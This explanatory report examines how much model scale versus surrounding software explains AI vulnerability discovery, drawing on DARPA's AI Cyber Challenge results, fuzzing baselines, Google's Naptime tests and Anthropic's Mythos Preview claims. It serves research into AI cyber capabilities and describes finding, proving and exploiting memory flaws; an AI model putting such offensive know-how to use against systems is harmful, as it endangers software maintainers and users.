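# Model scale and offensive cyber capability: evidence from automated vulnerability discovery

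## What does an automated bug finder do, and what does "model scale" mean?

Automated vulnerability discovery is the use of software to find security flaws in other software. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are mistakes that let an attacker do something the programmer never intended, such as crashing a server or reading someone else's files. Security engineers have long looked for them by reading code and running test tools on it, and large language models now do part of this work. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In its final, seven fully automatic systems searched open-source software for around 143 hours and tried to repair the flaws they found. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Anthropic's researchers say they used it to find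 thousands of serious zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers.

Neither result shows where the skill comes from. A bug-finding system consists of one or more models, a large amount of ordinary software and a budget for running both. Perhaps a small model with extra security training is enough, perhaps a very large general model is needed, or perhaps the ordinary software accounts for most of the skill and AI plays a minor role. Security teams care because the answer determines what they need to buy. Governments care because limiting the computing power used for training can restrain cyber capability only if that capability depends on it.

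### One flaw, from reading to repair

Suppose a file server accepts login messages. Each message starts with the length of the user's name, followed by the name. The programmer set aside 64 bytes of memory for the name, but the code copies as many bytes as the length given in the message, without checking that it is at most 64. A message that gives a length of 200 bytes therefore overwrites 136 bytes of memory used for something else.

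Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, splits the work on such a flaw into scanning, detection, triage, patching and sometimes building an exploit. He concludes from this split that the system matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, runs a commercial system of this kind, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the split is useful whether or not one accepts it.

Scanning means choosing which code to read. The projects in DARPA's final ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines, and reading all of it closely costs money. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the model score every file from 1 to 5 and started with the files that scored 5. The file that parses login messages would score high because it handles raw data from the network, while a file of constants would score 1. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter,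 and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used an open-source scanner that picks candidate files by simple pattern matching, without using a model.

Detection means recognizing, from the relevant lines, that nothing compares the length with 64. This is easy in the invented server because the 64 and the copying are close together. Flaws in real code often span several functions, so the system has to work out what one part of the program relies on another to do.

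The system next tries to prove that the flaw is real. It sends a message that announces 200 bytes to a running copy of the server and watches what happens. An input that reliably triggers a flaw is called a proof of vulnerability. Overwriting memory does not always cause a visible crash, so engineers build the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops it when it touches memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues rely heavily on this check. They say that all 112 bugs they reported in the Firefox browser using an earlier model, Opus 4.6, were real. Memory errors are unusually easy to confirm this way, whereas a server that fails to ask for a password does not crash.

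Triage discards false alarms. If another part of the server already rejects any message with a name longer than 64 bytes, for example, the missing check is harmless and a report about it wastes a maintainer's time. A tool that flags every function will "find" every flaw, so a count of flaws found means little without the false-positive rate, the share of sound code that a system reports as flawed. Even when that rate is low, most reports can be wrong. If a project has 1,000 sound functions and 10 flawed ones, a tool that flags all 10 and 50 of the sound ones has a false-positive rate of 5%, yet 50 of its 60 reports, or 83%, are wrong. In a live project nobody knows how much of the code is sound, so Galea Curmi and Wilde measure the share of reports that turn out false, that reviewers cannot settle or that nobody manages to prove, which is closer to the 83% figure than to the false-positive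 rate.

A defender then patches the flaw, here with a one-line comparison. Patching is harder than it looks because a patch can stop the crash without fixing the mistake. In the invented server, a hasty fix might check the length in login messages while a second type of message still reaches the same copying code. In *SoK*, a study of DARPA's contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two AI coding agents the proofs for the contest's planted flaws and ran automatic checks on their patches. Human reviewers then rejected 20 of the 53 patches from one agent that had passed those checks, and 26 of the 57 from the other.

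An attacker would instead build an exploit, a working attack based on the flaw. The proof only has to make the server misbehave, while an exploit has to make it misbehave in a way the attacker chose, despite the operating system's defences against such attacks. Many real flaws never become exploits. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues believe it would be hard to turn into a functioning exploit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It judged the model a clear advance in building exploits but found the advance in discovery much harder to establish.

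### Fuzzing, which needs no AI

Fuzzing, a much older method, would probably have caught the login flaw. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) describes the common modern form, coverage-guided fuzzing, as a loop. An engineer supplies a few valid inputs. The fuzzer changes one of them at random, runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If the changed input reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it for further changes. If the program crashed, or a tool like AddressSanitizer stopped it, the fuzzer saves the input, which is already a proof of vulnerability.

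To test the invented server, the fuzzer would start from an ordinary login message and change bytes at random. Eventually it would change the length to a number above 64, and AddressSanitizer would halt the program. This process uses no knowledge of what a login is, but fuzzers make up for that with speed, often running hundreds or thousands of inputs a second. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects, had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025.

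Fuzzing misses some flaws that language models might help find. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, a media library that had been continuously fuzzed for seven years. The fuzzers reached only about 19% of its code, and a researcher in GitHub's security lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in the library. A fuzzer may also miss flaws in code it does reach. In the researcher's teaching example, a fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times without triggering a division by zero, because the error occurs only when one field equals exactly 4,312. Other flaws need gigabytes of input, or more time than the few milliseconds a fuzzer allows each run. Suppose the login message also carried a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message, and the server discarded any message whose checksum did not match. The server would discard nearly every scrambled message,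 but someone who had read the code could compute the right checksum, and so could a model that can read code.

### The software around the model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To run a server, send it messages and read the crash report, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, splits up the work and checks the output. Many papers call this a harness, but fuzzing engineers use that word for the short program that feeds inputs to the code under test. The scaffold that Carlini and colleagues describe is simple. It starts an isolated container holding the program and its source code and gives the model a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model run in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy checks whether each report is real and worth attention.

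Teams in DARPA's contest built far more extensive systems, which the organisers called cyber reasoning systems. Each had to find flaws, prove them, patch them and run its own cloud machines without a human. Trail of Bits, a security firm, broke the job into fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where older tools were not enough. Theori, another firm, let the models direct as much of the work as possible. Because the same model can be used in such different systems, *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for vulnerability discovery, scores pairs of model and scaffold, and its controlled comparisons generally keep the scaffold fixed.

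### What "small" can mean

People who say that a small model found a bug may have any of three quantities in mind, and the three can come apart.

One measure of model scale is the number of active parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those used to process a given token (a word or piece of a word). In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few sections of the network, so the active parameters can be a small share of the total. Fort lists GPT-OSS-20b, with about 20 billion parameters in total and 3.6 billion active, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion in total and 37 billion active. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download them.

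Price is another measure of model scale. GPT-OSS-20b cost $0.11 per million tokens in Fort's tests. Models with fewer active parameters do less arithmetic per token, so they tend to be cheaper, but price also depends on the seller's margin and hardware.

The quantity that a cap on computing power would most directly limit is training compute: the total arithmetic done to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind the institute's database of models, gives a rule of thumb for language models:

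training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. When a developer keeps the token count secret, one can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve, typically 30 to 50%.

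Two made-up models show how far "small" can mislead.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Active parameters | 5 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 60 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |

Model A has a tenth of Model B's active parameters and would be much cheaper to run, but it took three times as much compute to train because its developer trained it on thirty times as much text. A headline about the 5-billion-parameter model that found a famous bug would be accurate about Model A, but a regulator could not use it to estimate training compute.

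Extra security training complicates the accounting further. Suppose a team takes an open model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it on another billion tokens of security material. By the same rule, the team uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the developer used 7.2 × 10²³, some 15,000 times more. Epoch AI records the later training separately and includes the base model's compute in the total, which is sensible for measuring how much compute it took for the capability to exist. For measuring how much the next team needs to get it, only the smaller number counts. Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, raises the same problem, since applying the rule to the small model leaves out the compute used to make the large one.

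Inference compute is the arithmetic done each time someone runs a trained model, and it is separate from training compute. At two operations per active parameter per token, a run of ten million tokens on Model A takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. A thousand such runs take 10²⁰ FLOP, 18,000 times less than training the model took. Bug hunting uses many runs because nobody knows beforehand which one will succeed. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over the OpenBSD operating system. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, though they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight.

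Fort argues that cheap models can read all the code, and that this coverage makes up for their lower intelligence per token. More inference can substitute for a better model in this way only if the cheap model recognises the flaw at least some of the time. Otherwise, more runs only add false alarms.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

If small models with further training on security tasks account for the strong results, then swapping one into a scaffold that works well with a frontier general model (an all-purpose model that took about as much training compute as anyone was using at the time) should reduce performance only slightly. The small model should also beat the version of itself from before the security training. Both tests need sound code as well as flawed code, because otherwise a model that reports flaws everywhere will pass.

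If frontier general models in a scaffold explain the results, the same swap should reduce performance, especially on work that needs long chains of reasoning. A general model should also do well without special training. Carlini and colleagues claim this of Mythos Preview, whose skill they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is a developer's account of its own model, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

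The remaining possibility is that conventional tools find most of the bugs and AI only helps. BugBuster, a finalist in DARPA's contest, worked roughly this way, using fuzzing and program analysis to search for bugs and language models for side jobs such as writing starting inputs. If conventional tools find most of the bugs, removing the model should only slightly reduce the number found. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this by running an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the contest's 63 planted flaws. In laboratory conditions it found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contestants' systems found 22 of the 29 it missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to the language models.

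The same explanation need not apply to every stage. For example, a fuzzer might find the login flaw even if only a frontier model could build an exploit from it.

We can rarely separate these explanations using a headline result, because everything in the system changes at once. After Anthropic gave a group of large organisations access to Mythos Preview, the count of high and critical vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that the programme came with up to $100 million in credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Contest rankings are similarly hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues call it "inherently difficult" to credit any single technique in DARPA's final, and much of the winner's lead built up after rival systems stopped working.

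An ablation changes or removes one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed, so any change in the result can be attributed to that part. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran something close to an ablation on four models in one bug-finding pipeline. They replaced a bare prompt with a carefully written one, added a map of how the program's functions call each other, and counted confirmed flaws weighted by severity. The weighted count rose 86% for Gemma, a small open-weight model, 36% for the mid-tier GLM-5.1, 20% for the cheap but strong Composer-2.5, and 2% for the frontier model GPT-5.5, which is within the noise between runs. This suggests that a better scaffold helps weak models most. Because the prompt and the map changed together, the comparison cannot show which one helped.

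Even a clean ablation should account for token use. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can judge if a known flaw affects a given project, compares two scaffolds on the same models. With GPT-5.5, one scaffold scored better on every measure but used more than twice as many tokens per case. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the two scored about the same, but their token use still differed by a factor of four.

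## Which models won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and what did they contribute?

All seven finalists in DARPA's contest combined fuzzing with general-purpose commercial models that were publicly available in mid-2025, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. The winning system also used a small model with extra training to choose pieces of code for a larger model to read. The final scores are a poor measure of each model's contribution because the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running.

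### The final

Forty-two teams entered the contest and seven reached the final. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, gives 26 June 2025 as the start of the scored round. DARPA announced the result on 8 August. During the roughly 143 hours that the systems ran unattended, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud machines and $50,000 in credits on commercial models.

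The organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source C and Java projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that no model could have memorised them in training. In 32 of the 48 scored tasks, a system had six hours to find flaws introduced by a code change. In the other 16, it had twelve hours to search a whole codebase. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one. Every scored project came with at least one fuzzing harness. A bug hunter working on an unfamiliar project often has to write one first, so the contest was easier than real work in this respect.

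A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether an outside bug report was valid, and up to 7 for correctly grouping the proof, patch and report that belonged to the same flaw. Proofs, patches and judgements lost value over time, down to half at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each task's points by an accuracy factor:

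accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of a system's submissions that were correct. A system lost almost none of its score at 90% correct, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. Since a patch earned three times as many points as a proof, a system that found many flaws but repaired few could not win.

### How many flaws the systems found

The published counts differ. Carney's award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, reported that the systems together had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43. The organisers later recounted and concluded that they had planted only 63, as an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains. This raises the share found to 86%. DARPA mistakenly writes that the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted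 and 80% of the 54 found.

Counts for single teams need more care. Kim and colleagues credit their own system with 43 of 70 flaws, but 70 is the old total of planted flaws, and the 43 probably includes some real ones. Their list of flaws that the system tried to patch includes two in HertzBeat, a monitoring tool in which Zhang and colleagues record no planted flaws.

DARPA announced 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the organisers' database, list 25 across ten projects, with ten of the flaws in C, and count 12 as patched. Nobody has published an explanation for the difference, but Carney said at the ceremony that more information would follow once disclosure to the maintainers was complete, so the higher figure probably reflects later checking. Many of the 25 are modest, such as memory leaks and inputs that make a Java program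 run out of memory. PDFBox, a library for PDF files, accounts for a large share.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. Models improved over that year, but the teams also rewrote their systems and the organisers changed the rules and budgets, so the jump from semifinal to final does not measure progress in models.

DARPA's cost figure is also hard to use. DARPA says teams spent about $152 per competition task, and it counts a proof, a patch, a judged report or a grouping as a success. By Carney's count, the teams spent $359,000 in total on cloud machines and models. The accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues give for each team imply about 430 correct submissions, or more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted correct duplicates as successes. Neither cost figure includes development, for which each finalist received $2 million.

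### Seven systems and their models

The table gives the official scores and the three models each team used most, as Carney listed them, and the spending that Trail of Bits (2025) reported. The discovery score is the part of a team's total earned for proofs of vulnerability.

| Team | Final score | Discovery score | Design | Most-used models | Spent on models | Spent on cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
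| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.7 | Several independent bug finders and eight patching agents | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.5 | Fixed steps, with models where older tools fall short | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 58.1 | Model-driven agents that work through a list of suspected bugs | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | $11,500 | $20,300 |
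| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54.8 | 23 simple model strategies, with basic fuzzing | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.9 | 53 components covering most known techniques | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.4 | Fuzzing first, with models in side jobs | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
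| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.7 | Older fuzzing system with several models added | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | $631 | $7,100 |

The list of most-used models can be a poor guide to spending. Team Atlanta's three most-used models are all from OpenAI, but Zhang and colleagues show that the team spent $20,000 on Anthropic's models and $6,600 on OpenAI's. Across all seven teams, Anthropic received about $55,000 of the roughly $79,000 that the organisers could break down by provider. Together, the teams spent less than a quarter of the $350,000 in credits available to them. Five of the seven used under 25% of their own allowance, and none used all of it.

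Ranking the teams by spending on models gives almost the same order as the final standings, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain changing places. Trail of Bits concluded that language models were worth the money, which may be true, but model costs also keep rising for as long as a system keeps running. The pattern does not hold for vulnerability discovery alone, where the team in sixth place overall came second with $1,100 of model calls.

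### Four ways to use a model

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, had separate groups build three bug finders and kept them apart so that one failure would not spread. One finder handled both C and Java, relied heavily on models and left the target program's build process alone. Another, for C, relied mainly on fuzzing and altered the program heavily as it compiled, and the third was for Java. Kim and colleagues report that 118 of the system's proofs passed the organisers' check and that 84 of these came from the model-heavy finder. That share is evidence for models, but it may partly reflect reliability, since the same finder was also the least likely to break on an unusual project. The C finder produced 18 accepted proofs and another 68 duplicates, so it often found real flaws that another part of the system had already reported.

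Using a variety of agents also helped Team Atlanta with patching. The best single agent patched 29 flaws well enough to pass the team's automatic tests, while the agents together patched 42. The organisers accepted 31 of the patches after reading them. Some logs were cut short, so the figures for individual agents are minimums.

Trail of Bits chose its mid-priced models because it believed a well-divided problem does not need the strongest one. Its system read 12.8 billion tokens, three times as many as Team Atlanta's, and cost less. Trail of Bits spent about $1.60 per million logged tokens and Team Atlanta about $6.20, though this comparison is rough because the organisers' token logs are incomplete. Kim and colleagues suggest that their stronger models may have given them richer analysis, but they offer no test of this. Claude Sonnet 4, which Trail of Bits used most, was mid-priced only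 by the standards of the leading companies. The team's second place is therefore evidence that a team can do without the most expensive model, but we can infer little from it about small ones.

Theori let models direct most of the search. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams before the result, describes Theori's system as starting with a static analyser, which checks code without running it. The analyser produces thousands of suspected bugs, and agents separate the real flaws from the false alarms. When an agent fails to trigger a flaw, its attempts go to the fuzzer as starting inputs. Theori spent $151 per point, less than any other team.

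Theori also submitted patches for flaws it had not proved. Team Atlanta counts three correct ones, a sign that models can sometimes understand a flaw well enough to fix it without running anything. But the strategy also produced many bad patches. Only 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches were correct, and the accuracy factor reduced its total by 16.3 points. Before penalties, Theori led Trail of Bits by about 227 points to 220.

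The 42-b3yond-6ug team, based at Northwestern University, built BugBuster, the fuzzing-first system. It proved 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta's system. Its patch score was only 14.2, but a bug in its submission code kept many patches from counting, so its low ranking is weak evidence about its design.

The split by language is more informative than the totals:

| Team | Discovery score, C | Discovery score, Java |
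|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 | 29.7 |

The fuzzing-first team nearly matched the winner in C, and the two most model-driven teams did best in Java. The Java comparison is fairer because the organisers released all but one of the planted Java flaws in the first two of seven phases, when most systems still worked. In C, some of the gap between teams is due to their systems crashing.

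42-b3yond-6ug did surprisingly well in Java. Each proof earned at most 2 points, so its score of 21.1 required at least 11 proven flaws. A plain fuzzer later found only 4 of the 23 planted Java flaws, though some of the team's 11 may have been real flaws rather than planted ones. The team also fuzzed with inputs collected before the contest and steered its fuzzers towards suspicious code. Its $1,100 of model calls may still have mattered a good deal, since a useful starting input costs little to write and a fuzzer can run variations of it for hours.

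### Fuzzing alone, and two simple patching agents

Zhang and colleagues later measured how hard each planted flaw was to find by testing basic tools on it. The fuzzer that found 34 of the 63 ran only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, with 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours to run. A flaw counted as found if any of three attempts succeeded. In the contest, each system had to divide its machines among dozens of harnesses without knowing which ones mattered. The 34 is therefore closer to the best fuzzing can do than to what the fuzzer would have scored in the contest.

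The contestants' systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, which suggest where the models helped. Fifteen were in tasks built around a code change, where a model could read the change and write an input aimed at it. Others required input in a strict format, such as a valid PDF with an embedded form, which random changes to an input almost never produce. Some required a transformation such as compression or URL encoding, which a model could recognise from the code and apply.

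This compares the combined finds of seven systems, which together spent $359,000, with those of one fuzzer. It does not isolate what the models contributed, because any seven different tools will find more than a single tool. Zhang and colleagues respond that Fuzzing Brain, which added almost nothing except models to standard fuzzing, still found several flaws that the fuzzer missed. That is reasonable evidence that models find flaws that fuzzing alone does not, but we cannot tell from it how many of the 22 each team would have lost without models.

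The fuzzer and every team missed seven flaws. Two of them, in the widely used data-transfer tool curl, required inputs that had passed through encryption or similar arithmetic, which the models repeatedly miscalculated. Several others shared one PDFBox harness, where an easily triggered hang stopped the systems from getting further.

Zhang and colleagues gave the proofs to two patching agents, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent and isn't specialised for security. MultiRetrieval, one of Team Atlanta's patching agents, looks up relevant code and uses prompts written for security patches. Human reviewers confirmed at least one correct patch from Claude Code for 33 of the 63 flaws and from MultiRetrieval for 31. Together, the agents correctly patched 36. Model usage cost $120 for Claude Code and $222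 for MultiRetrieval, but checking the patches took two person-weeks.

A general agent did as well as a specialised one when both ran on the same model. The teams' systems solved 16 cases that neither simple agent managed, often because they tested a patch against several proofs or fuzzed the repaired program again. Simple agents patched nine flaws that no team patched. Zhang and colleagues think most of the teams' failures on those nine came from missing proofs, overloaded schedules or crashes.

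These tests compare using models with not using them, and one patching agent with another. They do not compare small models with large ones, because Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on the same commercial model. The closest evidence on size is Team Atlanta's remark that smaller models like GPT-4o mini often did better than larger ones on its tasks. The team guesses that the model's 8 billion parameters are enough to understand code patterns without overthinking simple fixes. OpenAI has not published the model's size, and the team gives no scores, so this is at best a hint that a narrow task may not need a large model.

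### Why staying up decided the ranking

Team Atlanta won with almost 80% more points than the runner-up, but it built most of that lead after its closest rivals had stopped. The organisers logged no activity from Trail of Bits after the third phase or from Theori after the fourth. Lacrosse generated over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Team Atlanta's system also had failures, and could not run on any task built from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

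The later phases mattered because many of their points were easy. Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, held 12 planted flaws and first appeared in the third phase. Plain fuzzing could find most of these flaws, since the organisers had designed them to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. But the project has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, which filled disks and exhausted memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied just the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

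Small mistakes also caused some systems to miss flaws or discard valid proofs. One flaw in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, crashes the program only on the second run with the same input, so systems that tested each input once threw away a valid proof. Another flaw appears only under a checking tool other than AddressSanitizer, and only Trail of Bits' system among the seven handled it.

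Team Atlanta could have lost the same way. To protect the harnesses, its code skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of test projects, which would have switched off patching altogether. None of the projects in the final had such a name.

A better model would not have prevented most of these failures. Because the Trail of Bits and Theori systems did not keep running, their scores are weaker evidence about mid-priced models and model-driven search than they could have been. These designs could compete with the winner for the first few phases of the final, but it is unclear where they would have finished.

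### The one specialised model

The rules allowed teams to bring models they had trained themselves. Two teams fine-tuned existing open-weight models, training them further on their own data, but only Team Atlanta ran its model in the final. Trail of Bits, working from interviews, called it a 7-billion-parameter Llama, but Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* identifies it as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters.

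The idea came from a single flaw in Nginx, a web server, that the organisers had set in the semifinal. Team Atlanta ran Aider, an off-the-shelf coding agent, on the flaw 20 times, and only 5 of the resulting patches compiled. The prompt had left out two type definitions, which tell the compiler how certain data is laid out, because they were in other files. With the definitions added, 18 of 20 patches compiled. The agent was the same and the specialised model did not yet exist, so the whole gain came from the added code. The test measured only whether a patch compiled, and a patch can compile without fixing the flaw.

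Team Atlanta then trained the small model to find missing code of this kind. The model receives a crash report and names the functions, structures or types to look up. Ordinary software finds these and adds them to the model's input, and the model chooses again, for four rounds. A large commercial model then reads everything collected and writes the patch.

For example, one of the team's practice flaws is in a server that sets one bit in a small table for each requested feature but checks the feature number against the wrong limit. The right limit, 64, is a named constant in a separate header file. The retrieval model requested that constant, and the larger model used it to correct the check. The team reports that without the constant, the larger model's patches either failed to compile or did not fix the flaw.

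The team trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what scored well. At each step it made 12 attempts, and training favoured the choices that did better than the rest of the group. A small part of the score was for well-formed requests, and the rest depended on whether the final patch compiled, kept the program working and removed the flaw. GPT-4.1 wrote the patches during these tests, so the small model was learning what information GPT-4.1 needed.

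Training used only seven flaws and eight Nvidia A100 processors. The model trained on one flaw until it stopped improving, then moved to the next, and tended to lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

On 18 test flaws, all in C, three successive versions of the model led to 9, 11 and 10 sound patches. With so few cases, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance, so these results do not show improvement from one version to the next. Team Atlanta says that the untrained Llama had a "fair" baseline and that training brought measurable gains, but it gives no score for the untrained model on the same 18 flaws, so these results do not show what the training added. It also does not say whether the seven training flaws were among the 18.

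The specialised model failed in all three versions on two flaws in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, and one in the image library libpng. Flaws with the same names appear in the benchmark on which Kim and colleagues tested their other patching agents. MultiRetrieval, which fetches code without a specially trained model, produced a plausible patch for all three, as did three other agents. The comparison is loose, because the agents may have had more attempts and the tests may have differed, but it gives no reason to think that the trained model was better at finding context than a commercial model with good search tools.

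The small retrieval model's contribution to the victory is unknown. Team Atlanta shows one successful patch from the final, for a memory error in Wireshark, and does not say how many others the agent that used the model produced. Kim and colleagues break down the results for seven patching agents but do not list the retrieval model separately. The small model did at most one step of one stage, and a frontier general model wrote every patch that depended on it. Other attempts to train small models for security have gone further.

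### Why almost nobody used open models

According to Zhang and colleagues, the contest gave teams little incentive to try open models, so the final is weak evidence that those models were not good enough. Fine-tuning was uncertain and costly, and data was hard to get, so prompting a commercial model was the safer use of a team's time.

They do not mention the free credits, which probably also steered teams away from open models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 for development and another $50,000 for the final. A team that ran an open model had to pay for the machines out of its cloud budget, which it also needed for fuzzing. Most of the model credits went unspent, so teams gained nothing by saving on model calls. The near absence of open models is therefore weak evidence about what they could have done, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track for them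 in future contests.

Many of the people who analysed the contest had also competed in it. Ten of Zhang's 23 co-authors on the analysis also signed Team Atlanta's technical report. Others work at Texas A&M University, the home of Fuzzing Brain, or at Kudu Dynamics, which helped to run the contest. The scores come from the organisers' database, so a conflict of interest is unlikely to have changed them. It could more easily have affected the interpretation, particularly the judgement that Team Atlanta struck the best balance between research and engineering. The fuzzer and one of the two patching agents used as baselines also came from Team Atlanta's code. A strong fuzzer makes it harder for a result to count as a contribution from models, so that choice probably makes the figure of 22 more cautious.

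## How much of the success of Google's Big Sleep and Anthropic's Mythos came from the model?

Both systems depend on the model and on the software around it, but Google measured the effect of the software, while Anthropic measured the effect of the model. When Google's researchers gave the same models more tools, the stronger models went from near-total failure to near-perfect scores on a set of simple tests. Anthropic's researchers gave a new model the same task as its predecessors. It caused more than twice as many crashes and built exploits that the earlier models almost never managed. Neither company publishes the training compute of its models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's gain came from scale.

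### What tools added to an unchanged model

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, began in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. Language models had scored badly on these tests, and Meta's researchers had concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand blamed the format, which gave the model a whole C++ program and let it reply only with an input meant to break the program. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right.

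Naptime removed these restrictions and added four tools. A code browser looks up functions and the places that use them. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic and builds complicated inputs. A debugger runs the program, compiled with AddressSanitizer, and can pause it to show what is in memory. The model uses the last tool to report success, and ordinary software then checks whether the program crashed. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several theories in a single attempt, but this worked poorly, so they ran up to 20 independent attempts of at most 16 steps each.

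The table gives scores out of 1 over 20 attempts. In the overflow tests, the model must overflow a block of memory to make the program print a result it normally could not. In the memory-corruption tests, it must crash the program.

| Model | Overflow, Meta's prompt | Overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
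| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The memory-corruption figures come from a second round, after the researchers removed an accidental shortcut from the test programs.

Glazunov and Brand report a gain of up to 20 times on the overflow tests, from the 0.05 that Meta published for GPT-4 Turbo to 1.00, but this compares one attempt without tools to 20 attempts with them. When both have 20 attempts, the score rises fivefold, from 0.20 to 1.00. When both have one, it rises from 0.02 to 0.71. Even the 0.20 overstates how well the model did without tools, because the tests give half marks for an input of almost exactly the right length, and every success without tools was of this kind. The tools helped less with memory corruption. On a single attempt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored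 slightly worse with tools than without, and they gained only over repeated attempts.

Stronger models got more out of the tools, at least in the overflow tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing there, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lighter of Google's two models, scored 0.26, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.99. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to request source code, write a working Python script, run the program and report the result, and that smaller models rarely complete all four steps without a mistake.

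Some of the gap had other causes, though. The prompt didn't include the fact that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. Adding one sentence that said so raised Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72. On the original memory-corruption tests, with the shortcut still in place, Flash reached 0.67 and Pro 0.68 with 40 attempts.

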